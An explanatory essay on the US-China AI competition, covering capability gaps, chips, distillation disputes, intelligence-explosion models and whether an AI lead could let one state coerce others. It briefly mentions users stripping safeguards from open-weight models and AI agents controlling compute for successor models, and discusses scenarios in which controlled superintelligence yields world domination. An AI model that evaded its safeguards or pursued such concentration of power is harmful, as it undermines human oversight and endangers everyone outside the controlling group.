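# The US-China AI race and whether international cooperation could restrain the leading developer

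## What are the United States and China competing over, and who is ahead?

The United States and China build nearly all of the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI). Three American companies, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, make the strongest models. A larger and changing group of Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI), is some months behind. Commentators usually call this competition a race. Some strategists think a company or state with AI far better than anyone else's could use it for AI research, extend its lead, design new weapons and then dictate terms to the rest of the world. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) calls this the dominance doctrine and contrasts it with two rival views: that such AI would escape its makers' control altogether, and that AI will replace a great deal of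 human labour without upsetting the balance of power between states.

### Models and what goes into them

An AI model is, in practice, a very long list of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which computers process enormous quantities of text and other examples and adjust the weights a little each time the model does badly. Moonshot's Kimi K3, from July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights. Anyone who copies a model's weights has the model. American developers mostly keep their best weights on their own servers, while the leading Chinese companies often publish theirs for anyone to download, which makes the models "open-weight". Nobody can recall a model once its weights have been published. People who run an open-weight model on their own machines can also get around its safeguards, according to the *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's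 testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps records on AI models, estimates about 4 × 10²⁴ operations for DeepSeek-R1, the Chinese model that startled Silicon Valley in January 2025. Its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-5, released that August, is about sixteen times higher, though Epoch AI labels it speculative. Training on this scale takes very large numbers of specialised chips, so the United States uses export controls (government limits on selling or transferring goods and technology abroad) to keep the best chips out of China.

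A cheaper way to gain ground is distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026) writes in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that even using the stronger model to grade the weaker one's answers can count as distillation. Anthropic has traced distillation of its models to Chinese companies several times, but no outsider knows how much it helped them.

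AI development might lead to artificial general intelligence (AGI) and superintelligence. AGI is AI that can do nearly all economically useful mental work at least as well as skilled people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than any human at nearly all mental work, although some experts use a higher threshold, the combined intelligence of humanity. Since September 2026 the White House has also used "superintelligence" for AI in general, so an American official who uses the word may just mean existing models.

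An AI system is misaligned if it pursues aims its developers did not intend. Misalignment matters to the race because the dominance doctrine depends on whoever builds superintelligence being able to control it. If they cannot, the first country to build it gains nothing by being first.

### Three contests under one name

Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, count five races between the United States and China. People most often conflate three of them: building the most capable model, spreading AI through the economy, and using it in the armed forces and intelligence services. The other two are a race to supply the rest of the world with AI infrastructure and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries would do better to avoid.

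The United States leads in AI models, but the contest over economic use looks more mixed. The China researcher Kyle Chan told Congress in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers care most about this second contest, which covers the use of AI in factories, hospitals, laboratories and government offices. Kahl and Mitre judge American companies stronger in software but behind in physical industry, where China leads the world in installing robots and has factories that run around the clock without workers.

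Cheap models help China gain users. In July 2026 Chinese open-weight models held the top five places by weekly use on OpenRouter, a marketplace where software developers can use hundreds of competing models, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026). The ranking should be read with some caution because OpenRouter's customers are people who shop around, and it leaves out everyone who buys directly from OpenAI or Anthropic. But Axios' explanation, that most corporate work does not need the smartest model available, is sound.

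Military use is the hardest of the three to compare, because neither side publishes results. Kahl and Mitre think China has a structural advantage because the state directs commercial technology into the armed forces, a policy called "civil-military fusion", while American agencies buy slowly and get no early access to the newest models. Their view is a judgement rather than a measurement, though both are experienced observers and Kahl used to run policy at the Pentagon.

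A lead in one contest does not automatically carry over to the others. A country can have the best model in the world while its army takes years to buy it. The dominance doctrine begins with the contest over models, but a country must also use a better model successfully in its factories and armed forces to gain power over other states.

### The leading company and the leading country

"The leading developer" can mean a company or a state, and the two differ greatly in practice. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, contrasts three leading American companies with a changing group of dozens in China. The three American companies are close together. Qi (祁, 2026), in *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American large models ahead again?"), reports that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the index of the testing company Artificial Analysis at the start of December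 2026, while OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Neon both scored 62. The best Chinese model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47 and ranked twelfth.

If a regulator froze Anthropic's development, OpenAI and Google would soon take over first place, and the United States would have lost very little. Restraining the leading country would require binding all three companies at once, and the American lead would then last only until Chinese developers caught up. How soon they did would depend partly on how much of their progress relies on American chips and models. *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question* (tilmanr and Schaeffer, 2026) argues that anyone who wants American companies to slow down should estimate this catch-up time rather than today's gap.

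Who can impose restraint also differs. The US government can bind an American company by law, while China has to act through the American government or the supplies that American companies need. The two governments could also agree on limits for their armed forces and still leave every company free to train whatever it liked.

### How many months behind?

When analysts say that China is "seven months behind", they nearly always mean that the best Chinese model today matches the best American model of seven months ago. scaling01 calls this the backward-looking gap. The forward-looking gap is a forecast of how long China will need to match today's best American model, and it is usually longer. In July 2026 scaling01 put the backward-looking gap at about five months, but projected that Chinese developers would take 8.5 to 11 months to match Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had announced in April.

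Most of the better estimates rest on item response theory, a method from educational testing. It gives each model a capability *C* and each test a difficulty *D*, and supposes that the model's expected score depends on the distance between them:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here *a* is how sharply the test separates strong models from weak ones. When a model's capability equals the test's difficulty, its expected score is one half. Analysts fit all these values together to match the known scores as closely as possible, which lets them compare models that were never given the same tests. On CAISI's version of the scale, a 400-point increase multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. If a model solves half of a set of tasks, its odds are one to one, so a model 400 points higher would have odds of ten to one and solve ten in eleven.

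Through 2025 the gap was fairly steady, with Chinese models trailing US models by an average of seven months since 2023 on Epoch AI's index. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, wrote that China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. A more measured assessment in the newsletter Interconnects was that the gap had shrunk by about half. By late November assessments had become less favorable to China, and Ahmed (2026) put the gap at up to nine months in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*.

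| Date | Source | Chinese model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 to December 2025 | Epoch AI | best at each time | 7 on average (4 to 14) |
| April 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | about 8 |
| June 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2 | about 6 (level with GPT-5.2 of December 2025) |
| July 2026 | scaling01, from Artificial Analysis scores | Kimi K3 | 1.2 to 1.6 |
| July 2026 | scaling01, on Epoch AI's scale | Kimi K3 | 4.4 to 5.3 |
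| July 2026 | Interconnects | Kimi K3 | 3 to 5, down from 6 to 9 |
| November 2026 | Ahmed | Chinese models in general | up to 9 |

The two estimates by scaling01 concern the same model in the same week, but one is more than three times the other, mostly because of the choice of tests. Artificial Analysis chose its own weights for combining scores, and by scaling01's count, 58% of the total went to agent tasks and short coding problems, at which Kimi K3 was very good. Epoch AI's method accounts for how hard each test is. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, Kimi K3 was still behind an OpenAI model seven months older.

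Strong models all score near the top on easy tests, so those tests reveal little about the differences between them. In CAISI's evaluation, GLM-5.2 scored 91% and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 96% on a well-known set of graduate-level science questions. On an unpublished test that CAISI wrote itself, in which the model must rewrite a program in a different programming language, they scored 42% and 78%. Developers cannot tune a model to questions they have not seen, so the unpublished test is probably the better guide. Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2 between Anthropic's Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding, but CAISI found it well below the older Opus 4.6 on its own software test.

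Percentages are a worse measure of the gap than months, because they can change sharply when the tests change. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports that Bloomberg Intelligence put the Chinese shortfall at 6% in June 2026, a record low. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (China Daily, 2026), from the state-owned newspaper, put it at about 3% in October. The December scores of 47 and 65 amount to a shortfall of 28%. The figure rose because Artificial Analysis replaced its tests at the end of October, adding real software engineering, research tasks and more unpublished questions, not because Chinese models had collapsed. The same Kimi model ranked fourth on the old tests and twelfth on the new ones. Qi, who works in the Chinese AI industry, thinks the new tests are fairer, because what matters now is whether a model can do long and difficult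 work by itself.

The gap also varies by field, and in hacking a lag of a few months can mean a large difference in ability. GLM-5.2 was level with an American model only four months older, but American models had improved so fast in those months that Mythos Preview scored 57% on a test of writing attacks on software, against 21% for GLM-5.2. Kimi K3 did better than GLM-5.2 but was still far behind. In UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack on a company network, compared with 28.5 for the best American models.

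All these figures cover models that outsiders could test. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it, and scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back even stronger models. There may be unreleased Chinese models too, but the public rankings are more likely to understate the American lead than to overstate it. A reasonable reading of the 2026 evidence is that the United States leads by roughly four to nine months in general ability, and by more in cyber operations and the hardest software work.

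### Chips, electricity and money

The United States is furthest ahead in computing power. When Epoch AI counted large AI computing clusters in May 2025, it found about three-quarters of the capacity in the United States and about 15% in China, though the count covered only a minority of the world's clusters. American companies design most of the best AI chips, but a Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures nearly all of them, so neither country fully controls its own supply. A US Commerce Department official told Congress in June 2025 that Huawei, China's main domestic source, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. American designers were selling millions.

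Investment is just as lopsided. Stanford University's AI Index put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the United States and $9 billion in China, though this comparison understates China's effort because it leaves out most state funding. DW reports that American companies have spent hundreds of billions of dollars on advancing the frontier, while Chinese companies, short of high-end chips, have concentrated on cheaper models that are "good enough".

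Data centres need a lot of electricity, and China has the advantage there. It generated roughly 10,000 terawatt-hours in 2024, more than twice the American total. Abundant power cannot make up for China's shortage of chips today, but it would matter much more if China learned to make good chips in quantity.

The United States is ahead in models, computing power and investment, though most people would call its lead in models modest. People disagree about whether a lead of months could grow into one that no rival could counter. If it could, the practical question is whether anyone else could limit what the leading developer does, which neither country's lead has yet tested as of 2026.

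## Would a lead in AI grow or shrink?

If AI improves at a steady rate, a follower that is four to nine months behind will stay about that far behind. The dominance doctrine depends on the lead growing, and its supporters usually expect this to happen through an intelligence explosion, the rapidly accelerating progress that would result if AI did the research that improves AI. The British mathematician I. J. Good introduced the idea in 1965. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that outperformed people at all intellectual work could design a better machine, which could then design an even better one.

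The prize in this race is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead large enough to let its holder impose its will on all rivals, even if they unite. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) rejects racing but includes the intelligence explosion in the strongest case for it. On that view, once AI can greatly speed up AI research, both AGI and a decisive advantage are close.

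### How the loop would work

Researchers at an AI company think of ways to improve a model, write the code, run experiments, read the results and choose what goes into the next big training run. Models already do some of this work, especially the coding. A better model does more of it, and faster, so the company gets more research out of the same staff and chips. The next model then arrives sooner, or is a bigger improvement, and takes over more of the work.

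When AI is used to improve AI, each round of improvement may be faster or slower than the last, depending on how quickly the work gets harder. Bostrom modelled the rate of improvement as the skilled effort going into a system divided by the system's "recalcitrance", or resistance to improvement. When AI supplies the effort, effort rises with the AI's ability. Ability then grows exponentially if recalcitrance stays constant, but by the same amount each year if recalcitrance rises in step with ability. Bostrom also compared the time needed to reach superintelligence with the gap between competing projects. If it took days or weeks, the first project would probably finish before the second had begun, whereas several projects could keep pace if it took decades.

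More recent models mostly use a different equation, which Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, examines in detail:

dA/dt = kA^r

*A* is the AI's capability, *t* is time, *k* is a constant and *r* is how strongly current capability feeds into further improvement. Suppose a leader and a follower move along the same curve, with the follower a year behind. If *r* is 1, growth is exponential and the ratio of the leader's capability to the follower's stays constant. If *r* is less than 1, the ratio shrinks. With *r* at one half, for example, capability grows with the square of time, so the leader has four times the follower's capability after two years but only 1.23 times after ten. If *r* is more than 1, the ratio grows without limit. The dominance argument therefore depends on *r* being above 1, at least for a while.

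Economists' work on research productivity suggests where *r* comes from. If AI does all the research and the number of chips stays fixed, then

r = 1 + λ − β

λ (lambda) is the benefit of adding researchers. It is at most 1, because twice as many researchers duplicate some of each other's work and make less than twice the progress. β (beta) is how quickly ideas get harder to find. The loop accelerates if λ is larger than β and fades if it is smaller. Unfortunately measurements of AI capability are rough, and Ord warns that if the true values are near the borderline it will be extremely hard to tell which side they are on. A few years of accelerating progress would be evidence for an explosion, but they would not prove that one was under way.

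Ord's own main contribution concerns how long each trip round the loop takes, which Ord calls the generation time. In 1985, the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs doing research that could keep doubling the speed of the computers they ran on. If the first doubling took two years, the second would take one year, the third six months, and after four years the computers would be infinitely fast. This is impossible in practice because no generation time can fall to zero. An AI agent can redesign the software around it in seconds, but a better method of pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) takes months to design, and a successor to the machines that print today's chips would take decades. The quickest loops change only a small part of what makes a model good, so Ord expects them to run out of improvements early.

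On the path Ord finds plausible, the growth rate climbs from a human pace to a much faster machine pace, stays there for a time, and then falls as capability approaches a ceiling, which might be set by the algorithms, the chips or the training data. The leader would pull away during the climb, and the follower would catch up somewhat once the leader leveled off, provided both faced the same ceiling. The lead could be enormous but temporary, so a great deal would depend on what the leader could do with it while it lasted.

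Which country benefits from an intelligence explosion depends on which kind occurs. In *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (2025), Tom Davidson, Rose Hadshar and William MacAskill of the research organisation Forethought distinguish an explosion driven by better software alone, one that adds better chip designs, and one that also adds the production of more chips. They expect a software explosion to concentrate power in one company or country, because it needs no new factories and could happen inside a single developer's data centres. An explosion that included chip production would start more slowly and spread its gains across many countries and industries. Sceptics cited by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) point out that even brilliant ideas have to pass through procurement and production. This objection is much stronger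 against an explosion that depends on factories than against one that needs only software. A software explosion would also favour the United States, given its lead in models and chips, while China's factories and electricity would count for much more in an explosion that included chip production.

### What a six-month lead would be worth

A lead of a given length gives a larger advantage when AI research moves faster. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves about sixfold a year, so a developer can train a model of a given capability with about a sixth of the computation needed a year earlier. If AI research runs at *s* times its normal speed and the leader is *L* years ahead, the leader's advantage in efficiency is 6^(s × L). The figures below are illustrations, not forecasts.

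| Follower's distance behind | Normal speed | Twice as fast | Ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six months | 2.4 | 6 | 7,776 |
| Two months | 1.35 | 1.8 | 20 |

At the normal speed of AI progress, a follower six months behind could match the leader's model by using 2.4 times as much training compute, which is expensive but possible for a rich company with enough chips. At ten times that speed, the leader would make five years of ordinary progress in those six months, and the follower would need 7,776 times as much compute, which is more than anyone could buy.

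Ord also uses the example of a tenfold speed-up, which he notes could be dangerous even if progress never got any faster than that. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which more than half of the AI researchers gave at least even odds that technology would be developing more than ten times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

The calculation probably overstates the lead, though. It assumes that the tenfold pace lasts for the whole six months, but current methods may not have five years of progress left. It also measures efficiency, and a developer whose models are thousands of times cheaper to train is not thousands of times more powerful.

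### Is AI research already speeding up?

The best evidence of acceleration comes from Anthropic. Staff from the evaluation group METR worked at the company from August to October 2026, reviewing internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR estimated Anthropic's models had improved at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) reports that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year.

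These numbers are less certain than they look. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the tests, and it falls to 1.4 when METR includes other developers' models. Most of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers, but much of research is deciding what is worth trying. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that outsiders cannot check most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it on the grounds that it could help other developers. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) adds that Anthropic's July models may have crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research, though METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

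By contrast, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of the company's AI research. Parts of the work were being automated, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet...* (2026) reports that AI wrote most of the laboratory's production code, but a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. It also reports that DeepMind's internal capability index had risen at a steady rate. Argon scored above the trend, which DeepMind attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

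The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of DeepMind's leaders, said in an interview that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that helps to build its successors, was a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). According to Radar Digital's *Google DeepMind advances in recursive AI self-improvement*, AI agents already control part of the computing power used to develop the next Gemini models.

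The two statements conflict less than they seem to. Ideas get harder to find, so a laboratory may need more research effort each year to keep improving at the same rate. AI could supply much of that extra effort, and so be a major factor in the gains, without making progress accelerate. Things may also have changed between the work on Argon and the interview. Where the two statements do conflict, the October report deserves more weight than the interview answer because it rests on measurements.

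On this evidence, AI is probably speeding up AI research at one or more American companies, so far by roughly a factor of two at most. At that speed, a six-month lead is worth a factor of about six. After a year of faster progress, Anthropic's best model was still only slightly ahead of OpenAI's and Google's in December. Nobody has shown that this feedback loop is strong enough to turn a small lead into a decisive one.

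### How followers catch up

Finding a new method costs far more than copying it. Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, in 2017, and every leading developer has used it since. DeepSeek published the training method for its R1 model in January 2025. Leading companies now keep more of their methods secret, but employees take what they know with them when they change jobs. Yao Shunyu, a former OpenAI researcher, became chief AI scientist at the Chinese company Tencent in December 2025.

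Espionage can spread secrets faster. In January 2026 an American jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of stealing thousands of pages of the company's AI secrets to benefit China. Some analysts cited by Rendall and colleagues think spying would make any advantage from superintelligence short-lived. But a thief who copied a leading model's weights would still need many chips to use the model on a large scale.

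Open-weight models help followers without theft, since a company can build on one instead of starting from nothing. They help weaker developers catch up with the best open model more than they help anyone catch up with the leader.

All these channels take time, and the same delay leaves a follower further behind when progress is fast. In the tenfold example, a follower that learned the leader's methods after two months would face a factor of 20 instead of 7,776. If the methods took six months to arrive through published papers or new recruits, they would be out of date by five years of progress at the ordinary pace. Stolen weights would be much more up to date. Security against theft would therefore matter far more to both the leader and the follower in an intelligence explosion than it does at today's pace.

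### The distillation dispute

Distillation is the channel that the US and Chinese governments have argued about most openly. A developer sends many questions to a stronger model and trains its own model to produce similar answers. It does not need the stronger model's weights, and it avoids much of the cost of working out how to get good answers.

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (February 2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and a third Chinese company, MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for 3.4 million and DeepSeek for only about 150,000. If those counts are even roughly complete, Claude's answers can explain little of DeepSeek's progress, though they may explain more of the other two companies' progress.

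On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies officially accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, as The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms...* (2026). Distillation is not illegal in itself, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms of service restrict the use of their models' outputs to build competing ones. Chinese officials had reportedly responded to the charge at talks in July by defending distillation as a standard technique. They are right that it is standard, and American developers also use it to make small, cheap versions of their own models, but the US complaint is about copying another company's model against that company's terms.

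It is harder to tell how much of China's progress comes from distillation. Reuters, in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals...* (2026), quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington sees distillation as the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. American officials have an interest in presenting Chinese progress as copying, and people close to the Chinese companies have the opposite interest. The test results are consistent with either account. GLM-5.2 did far better on a well-known science test than on CAISI's unpublished one, which one might expect if it had learned to imitate another model's answers, but also if its developer had simply tuned it to public tests.

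If American companies paused work on improving their models, the effect on their lead would depend on why China has kept up. If distillation is the main reason, Chinese progress would slow soon after the pause began, and the United States would lose less of its lead than the present gap suggests. If it is a minor reason, Chinese developers would keep improving their models and overtake the American ones. Distillation also works only while the leader lets outsiders use its best model. During an intelligence explosion, a company could keep that model for its own research. Followers could then learn only from its older models, when each month of delay would set them back most.

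## Could a lead in AI give one country the power to coerce others?

The dominance doctrine holds only if a lead in AI also gives a country power over other states. Bostrom defines a decisive strategic advantage as one sufficient "to achieve complete world domination".

World domination is a very high bar, and whether a technology is enough to achieve it depends on what other countries have. EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* points out that a technology that could have dominated the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. Dominating other countries can also be much harder than threatening to destroy them. North Korea, for example, can threaten cities that it could not govern.

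The closest historical case is the American monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949. In *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), an online discussion of Bostrom's chapter on the subject, one participant thought the United States could have dominated the world by bombing Soviet cities. Another replied that the Soviet Union had recovered from losing much of its territory and army and most of its industry to Germany, so losing a few more cities would not have crippled it. The case shows that sole possession of a terrible weapon does not by itself produce domination, but the United States never tried to use its monopoly this way, so it is unclear what a more ruthless government might have achieved.

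### Two arguments for dominance

The best-known military argument comes from Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He expects superintelligence to do the work of billions of scientists and engineers, which could advance military technology by a century in less than ten years. He compares the result to the 1991 Gulf War. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, and the American-led coalition had no great advantage in numbers. But the coalition was 20 to 30 years ahead in military technology, with guided weapons, early stealth aircraft and better sensors, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. By Aschenbrenner's figures, the coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq had 20,000 to 50,000 dead and lost more than 3,000 tanks.

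If technology advances at ten times its normal pace, a lead of two or three years equals 20 to 30 years of normal progress, the same as the gap in 1991. America's present lead in AI is four to nine months, which would equal 20 years only if military technology advanced at 27 to 60 times its normal pace. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of months could still be decisive in a rapid intelligence explosion, because the leader might have AI far above human level while its rival's was still roughly at human level.

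The Gulf War is a weaker precedent than it looks. The coalition had already built its weapons and trained people to use them, whereas a lead in AI begins as knowledge that a country must still turn into weapons. Iraq also had no nuclear weapons to deter an attack. The coalition drove Iraq out of Kuwait but left Saddam Hussein in power, so even a crushing military victory gave it limited control over Iraq.

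William MacAskill and Rose Hadshar describe a less warlike path in Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026). If the first project to build AGI can control it, someone must decide what the AI should do when its written rules are unclear, and the obvious choice is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion then turns AGI into superintelligence, the board controls a system that might automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop anyone else from building a rival. The project would then be a world government in practice, without anyone having planned it. Others would regain power only if the board chose to give it back, for instance by publishing the model.

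MacAskill and Hadshar call these powers speculative and present the note as work in progress. They think the outcome depends on how fast the explosion is, how long it lasts, who owns the project and how little the project needs from outsiders. They consider a private company the least likely to end up ruling the world, because its government has far more force, can monitor it and can take it over. A government project has no higher authority over it, though other countries could threaten war or withhold parts of the chip supply chain to get access to the model.

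The AI researcher Paul Christiano made a similar point about companies in KatjaGrace's discussion. He argued that even if a team with a billion-dollar budget became 10,000 times more productive, it would produce only a modest fraction of the world's output. He thought others would be more likely to seize such a firm's assets by force than the reverse. The largest AI companies now spend many billions, so the budget in his example is out of date, but a company without an army is still vulnerable to seizure.

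### Economic growth

AI that could do nearly all work would let a country grow about as fast as it could build computers and robots. Aschenbrenner thinks growth might reach tens of percent a year. If two countries started with equal economies and one grew at 30% a year while the other grew at 3%, the first economy would be about ten times the size of the second after a decade, and that country could build far more weapons.

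James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford University, doubts that wealth on this scale would give a country control over a nuclear-armed rival. His chapter in Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), produced with the research organisation RAND, uses "AGI" for everything from today's models to superintelligence. Fearon's main example is North Korea, which has less than half of South Korea's population, 7% of America's, and a tiny economy compared with either country's. Before nuclear weapons existed, such a country would have been helpless against a determined great power unless it had a strong ally. Now North Korea's nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion, and the United States has not been able to force it to give them up.

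Fearon compares conflict between great powers before nuclear weapons to a wrestling match, which the stronger side usually wins. Conflict between nuclear powers is more like an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A state that is losing on the battlefield can still accept more risk, so the outcome depends at least as much on which side cares more about the issue as on which side is stronger.

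This objection applies only to the nine countries that have nuclear weapons and to those with a reliable nuclear-armed ally. A country with ten times the output of its nearest rival could put great pressure on the rest through trade, loans and access to its technology, and might never need to fight. Growth could therefore give a country a great deal of power over most of the world without giving it a decisive strategic advantage.

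### Hacking and code-breaking

Hacking needs no new factories, so it is probably the quickest way to turn better software into power. The American lead in hacking is also unusually large. *Tipping the Scales* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives two reasons why AI might favour attackers. The most capable AI is becoming expensive to run, so defenders may not be able to afford it for every system they protect, while an attacker can concentrate on one weak point. Future AI might also carry out whole attacks by itself at machine speed, which would make hacking much more useful in an invasion.

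But the damage from a cyberattack is usually temporary. Fearon notes that an attacker who shut down a rival's nuclear command system would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the system recovered. The rival can also disconnect ("air-gap") its most important computers from outside networks. If both countries have hacked each other, neither can be sure that a complicated military operation will work, and Fearon thinks this might make them slightly less willing to start one. He is less confident about a one-sided advantage, because a country that could expel every enemy hacker while shutting down the enemy's communications might greatly strengthen a conventional attack, at least for a time.

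Code-breaking offers a more lasting advantage, because the victim may never find out. In 2026 AI produced several new results in cryptography, which hint at how much an AI developer could learn before anyone else. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described an attack on HAWK, a candidate US standard for digital signatures. A digital signature proves who sent a message, and HAWK's designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, which could break most signature methods now in use.

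Experts had reviewed the cryptographic scheme HAWK for two years before Mythos Preview, working with a researcher who did not specialize in this kind of cryptography, found a symmetry in HAWK's mathematics that allowed a faster attack. The work took 60 hours and about $100,000 in usage costs. The attack halved the effective length of HAWK's keys. For the smallest version, the expected work to recover a key fell from 2⁶⁴ operations to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million, though larger keys remained impractical to break. HAWK's designers withdrew it the day after Anthropic published the attack, according to The Hacker News (2026).

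Nobody was using HAWK, so the discovery put no one's messages at risk. But for several weeks only Anthropic and the people it told knew about the attack. Anthropic informed HAWK's designers in June and gave advance copies to the US government and industry partners. A less scrupulous developer could have kept the attack secret and waited for HAWK to come into use.

The results Anthropic published on 30 November were more relevant to working systems. They concerned lattice cryptography, which relies on hard problems about regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two US standards use it, ML-KEM for exchanging secret keys and ML-DSA for signatures. In *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, Otto (2026) reports that unreleased Claude models found a new quantum attack on the mathematics behind these standards.

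The attack does not break either standard. The number of operations it needs grows more slowly than cryptographers had expected as one dimension of the lattice, called its degree, increases. But both standards keep the degree fixed at 256 and gain security by adding more components. According to CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a panel of cryptographers, the attack would need far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations to break even the smallest versions. Previously known attacks would need far fewer operations, and those are impractical too. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, written for the security company Trail of Bits, also concludes that lattice cryptography remains secure. CIRG expects the attack to improve soon, so its assessment may not hold for later attacks.

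A more serious case emerged two days later. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that three US agencies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), announced that AI companies had told them of discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The agencies saw no "immediate and widespread threat", but the NSA told operators of the government's most sensitive networks to speed up their move to new encryption. Britain's cyber agency then confirmed that at least one discovery was new and valid, according to Martin (2026) in *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*. The agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels.

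The US government and at least one ally know about a weakness in encryption algorithms that other countries may not have found. This is the best evidence so far that a lead in AI can produce a secret advantage over other states. Neither government has named the algorithms, so outsiders cannot judge how useful the knowledge is. The public warning also gave other countries a reason to replace their encryption.

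Secret knowledge is better for spying than for coercion. To make a threat believable, a government may have to show what it can do, but a rival that learns its codes are broken will change them. *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, uses formal models and historical cases to study when states reveal a disruptive capability and when they hide it. Code-breaking is an extreme case because revealing the capability can destroy most of its value.

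### Autonomous weapons

Aschenbrenner imagines robot factories producing billions of drones and robot armies to fight alongside them. Drones have already changed wars without superintelligence. Fearon notes that they helped Azerbaijan conquer Nagorno-Karabakh and helped Ukraine hold back Russian advances.

A military with a better design for a drone swarm still has to buy the drones, build them and learn to use them. Fearon therefore thinks the greatest military effect of AGI may be to make the defence industry more efficient, which depends on how well a society and its government work as well as on its AI. China's strength in manufacturing would help it here, and a country that is second in AI could still be the first to put a million good drones into service.

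Fearon also guesses that AI weapons will favour defenders once both sides have them, because attackers must cross open ground, exposed to the defender's sensors and guns. Perry World House's *International Security and Artificial General Intelligence* distinguishes the advantage of making smarter decisions from that of making faster ones, and similarly expects political and military realities to limit the value of both.

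The first country to use such weapons could still gain a lot before others adapted. China, for example, might use better targeting to disable American forces in the western Pacific at the start of an attack on Taiwan. That would be a historic shift in power in Asia, but it would not let China dictate terms to the United States.

### Undoing nuclear deterrence

A country deters a nuclear attack by being able to retaliate even after the worst attack its enemy could carry out, an ability strategists call a secure second strike. Countries protect this ability by hiding some weapons on submarines and moving others around on trucks. If AI took the second strike away from everyone except the leader, Fearon's comparison with an auction would no longer apply, because the leader's rivals would have nothing to bid with.

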